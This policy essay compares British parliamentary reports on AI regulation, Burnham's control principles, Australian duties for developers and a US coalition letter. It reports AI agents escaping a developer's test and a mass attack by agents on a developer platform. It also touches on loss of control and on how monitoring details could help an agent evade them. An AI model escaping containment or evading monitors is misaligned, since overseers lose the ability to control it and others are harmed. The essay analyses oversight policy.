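- no independent verification of companies' safety claims
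- weak controls on training, containment and companies' own use of unreleased models
- no requirement for evidence of safety before release
- no mandatory incident reporting
- no power to restrict or halt deployment
- too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open weights
- inadequate liability and redress
- too little protection for whistleblowers

Several of these gaps closely match the summer's events. The agents escaped a test, which is a failure of containment during a company's own work, and the Australian government learned of it late, which mandatory reporting is meant to prevent. In December, Mollick had recommended responding quickly to new harms instead of writing detailed rules beforehand. His approach depends on officials learning about harms promptly, so even a government that prefers it would need a reporting duty.

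Eight of the committee's eleven members in November had been at the April hearing, so new membership does not explain the turn to frontier safety. But the April session was about the workforce, and MPs might have asked about safety if that had been the topic. They still used Hall's evidence, citing that hearing in their opening chapter for the claim that Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance, the business of testing and certifying AI.

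The MPs began with economic growth, estimating that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to output, and argued that people would not adopt a technology they didn't trust. They wrote that recent incidents had damaged that trust, so safety rules would help the economy. American rights groups had made the same argument to the White House in 2025, with little success.

The argument needs more evidence than the summary provides. An attack by AI agents on a platform for developers may not deter a builder or a dentist from using AI software. In April, Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, had given the MPs other explanations for slow adoption, including weak management and firms already left behind by earlier digital technologies. Frontier safety rules would do little about either. The case for the ten gaps does not depend on the link to adoption, since the harm would matter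 even if adoption were unaffected.

### Two reports compared

| | Human rights committee, September | Business committee, November |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Over 70 submissions and ten sessions, ending in February | The 13 October session, earlier hearings and some written evidence |
| Main subject | Discrimination, privacy and redress | Ten gaps in frontier safety |
| The other committee's subject | Would ban very powerful systems that could evade human control | Wants a digital rights framework as one of five approaches, and better redress |
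| AI Security Institute | Companies work with it voluntarily; it has no statutory power | It is not a regulator; voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models |
| New law | An AI Bill, a single regulator, bans and prior approval for high-risk systems | A duty on developers to prevent harm, targeted rules and criminal penalties for misuse |

Each committee gave the other's subject little space, though neither called it a distraction. The section on bans in the Joint Committee on Human Rights report is about a page long, and the business committee's chapter on digital rights is about two.

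The committees agreed most closely that developers, as well as the organisations that use AI, should have legal duties. The human rights committee reached this view by considering hiring software and face recognition, and the business committee by considering agents that escape from tests. The Future of Life Institute had linked these concerns in 2021, when it told the European Commission that rules based on a system's intended purpose would leave out the people who built it.

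Both committees also wrote about human control, but they meant different problems. The human rights committee's warning that a "human in the loop" is not enough was about officials who approve whatever the software recommends, while the business committee used "loss of control" for systems that act on their own. A duty to keep a person in charge could apply to both problems, but giving officials time to question each decision would not have helped with 1,200 agents on a message board nobody was watching.

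The committees differ over institutions. The human rights committee wants one statutory regulator for AI. The business committee does not include the lack of one in its list of ten gaps, and its summary instead asks ministers to explain how existing and new laws would fit together. The human rights committee would ban dangerous systems but does not define the danger, while the business committee puts the lack of definitions and thresholds first on its list.

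Both were also asking for legislation that ministers had promised. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government said it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but more than two years later there was no bill.

### Crying wolf or keeping quiet

The October witnesses gave evidence on whether companies exaggerate the dangers of their products or play them down, a question that matters for every company submission. Hall had told the MPs that companies exaggerate. According to Koopman (2026), in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*, Kokotajlo said that he had felt pressure to "mince my words a bit" in public and that OpenAI had stopped some internal research and forecasts from being published. Adler described resistance inside the company to calling its technology "dangerous".

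Both accounts may be right. Hall's examples were product announcements, where a company that talks about danger also advertises its product's power. The former employees were talking about research and forecasts, which might alarm regulators without helping to sell anything. A company could therefore talk up danger at a launch and avoid the word in its submissions. OpenAI's 2023 comment to NTIA fits this pattern, since the company avoided the word "extinction" only two weeks after its chief executive had signed a statement about extinction.

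The testimony is limited because both men left before the US Action Plan consultation of 2025, and Adler acknowledged that the culture might have changed since he left in late 2024. Kokotajlo resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly, so he is not a neutral witness, although people who leave over safety are also most likely to know about it. Internal documents would be stronger evidence than either man's memory, which is one reason the MPs' call for whistleblower protection matters to researchers as well as regulators.

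### Ministers change their tone

Narayan joined the cabinet in July, when a new government under Andy Burnham took office. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, that the government's "overriding priority" was the safety and security of the British people and that it was keeping the full range of interventions under consideration. The letter made no commitments, but it was a change from February, when he had used the same office to steer attention away from long-term risk.

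On 30 November Byrne asked Burnham about loss of control at a hearing of the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of select committees question the Prime Minister. Byrne said companies were beginning to use AI to improve AI without people in the loop. Burnham read from a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute, whose experts believed, while "highly uncertain", that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Byrne published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

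Burnham said that humans "have to remain in control of this technology" and set out four principles. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must check how developers manage the risks. The fourth, "AI for good", is that developers should concentrate their models in the hands of good actors. Byrne said the principles echoed many of his committee's. The second and third correspond to gaps on the committee's list, but the principles do not themselves create powers. Burnham called them the start of a conversation that would continue when Britain takes over the G20 presidency.

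Byrne's committee probably helped bring the subject to the Prime Minister's attention, but Burnham gave other reasons for speaking: the institute's letter, talks with other leaders and with AI companies, and a rise in cyberattacks. He said more AI-assisted attacks had been reported to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. None of these reasons came from a consultation. In 2023, Rishi Sunak had also met the companies before his government's white paper consultation closed. In both years, ministers adopted frontier-risk language mainly after conversations with people they already knew.

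### Australia returns to duties for developers

Australia set aside mandatory guardrails in December 2025. Its Parliament set up a joint committee in August 2026, before the government knew about the Medicare breach, so the breach could not have been the reason. The committee sent a letter in October, and critics complained that it had favoured company witnesses. A proposal for six duties on frontier developers followed on 10 November.

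The timing suggests that the breach helped revive an idea the government had dropped less than a year earlier. The organised submissions of 2023 had helped produce an official category for frontier models but no obligations. A breach of the government's own systems was a more pressing reason to act, and it let officials describe the danger without relying on predictions.

The complaint about witnesses applies to any inquiry that proceeds mainly by invitation, because the balance of evidence reflects the committee's choices. Anyone can answer an open call, and a reader can count who did. In London, the business committee heard four company representatives on 13 October, but it heard their critics first, so the companies had to respond to them.

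### An American coalition

On 16 September, two days after the British human rights committee reported, 20 organisations and five individuals sent the leaders of the US Senate a letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published (ARI, 2026). The signatories wrote that the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts should have made clear that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They wanted government to set binding safety standards, independent experts to evaluate models, and Congress to leave the states free to pass stronger laws.

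| Kind of organisation | Signatories |
|---|---|
| AI safety and AI policy | Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI, FAR.AI, Future of Life Institute, Humans in Control, Secure AI Project |
| Consumers and technology accountability | Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Public Knowledge, Tech Oversight Project |
| Democracy and activism | Common Cause, Issue One, Demand Progress Action, CommonDefense.us |
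| Children and families | Common Sense Media, Design It For Us, Institute for Family Studies |
| Economic policy | Economic Security Project Action |

Twelve of the 20 signatories are not mainly AI groups. The language was not new to some of the signatories. The Future of Life Institute had warned of catastrophe for years, and the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm signed, published the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Encode and the California arm of Economic Security Project Action had co-sponsored SB 1047, the vetoed California bill on catastrophic harm, so the economic policy group's signature was less surprising than its name suggests.

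Public Knowledge moved further. In 2023 it asked NTIA for accountability measures under democratic control, and in 2024 it welcomed the decision not to restrict open models because openness had helped people hold companies to account. Both positions are compatible with a belief in catastrophic risk, but neither emphasized it. A researcher would have to compare the letter with earlier submissions by Common Cause and Consumer Reports before saying the same of them.

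A joint letter is also weaker evidence of what each signatory thinks than a submission it wrote alone, because one text has to suit everyone. In 2019, that need for agreement pushed the EU expert group's longer-term examples into a footnote. The 20 organisations that signed this letter still agreed to mention existential risk in the second paragraph, qualified by "plausibly". Nobody had asked them a question, so their wording cannot have been taken from an official request.

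The letter's argument is familiar from consumer protection. The signatories wrote that technology companies could not be allowed to set their own product safety rules, and asked for standards and audits. Under this argument, an agent that escapes from its developer is one more unsafe product. Bristow and colleagues had observed in 2024 that people worried about present harms and people worried about catastrophe both distrusted companies' self-regulation, and the letter relies on that shared distrust.

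The coalition's letter linked frontier risk to consumer protection but did not mention discrimination. The Leadership Conference, EPIC and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had all raised rights in earlier consultations, did not sign it. This gives some support to the charge of distraction, though a short letter about one bill has to leave most things out, and the British human rights committee covered both frontier risk and fairness.

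### What companies want, and what they would gain

By the autumn of 2026 the companies' public and private positions were hard to reconcile. The American signatories acknowledged that companies had made progress on voluntary agreements to reveal more about frontier development. After the October hearing, Byrne complained of "disarray among the tech giants" over which rules were needed. Burnham told MPs that some people in the leading laboratories had told him directly that intervention was necessary because progress was accelerating without guardrails.

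Rules could benefit some of these companies more than others, as the regulatory capture argument of 2023 suggested, and the effect would depend on which of the committee's ten gaps they addressed. A duty to report incidents would add little work for a company that already publishes them. Safeguards for irreversible releases would mainly restrict developers that publish model weights, such as Meta and several Chinese firms, and leave their closed competitors unaffected. Burnham's idea of keeping models in the hands of good actors would have the same effect. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not ask NTIA for such limits in 2024.

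Support for statutory access to unreleased models and a power to stop deployment would be better evidence of sincere concern than support for transparency, because the burden would fall mostly on the companies with the most capable models. A company might still prefer these two measures to the human rights committee's ban, which would forbid the product that OpenAI and others are trying to build.

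Independent verification would create its own conflicts of interest. Burnham suggested that experts might be embedded in the laboratories, where they could see more but might also grow close to the people they were checking. Britain hopes to sell assurance abroad, so it would have a commercial interest in calling for worldwide testing.

The companies also employ people who know government well. Lord Booth-Smith, who spoke for Anthropic at the October hearing, had been Rishi Sunak's chief of staff. In her September letter, Onwurah questioned Anthropic's appointment of Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, to a global lobbying role while he remained chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. She called this a clear conflict of interest and asked whether recusal could deal with it.

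On 30 November, Byrne also told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions are reasonable, because a detailed account of a monitoring system could help an AI agent or a thief get around it. Under voluntary arrangements the company decides which redactions are reasonable, but a statutory right of access would let the AI Security Institute read the full text and judge for itself.
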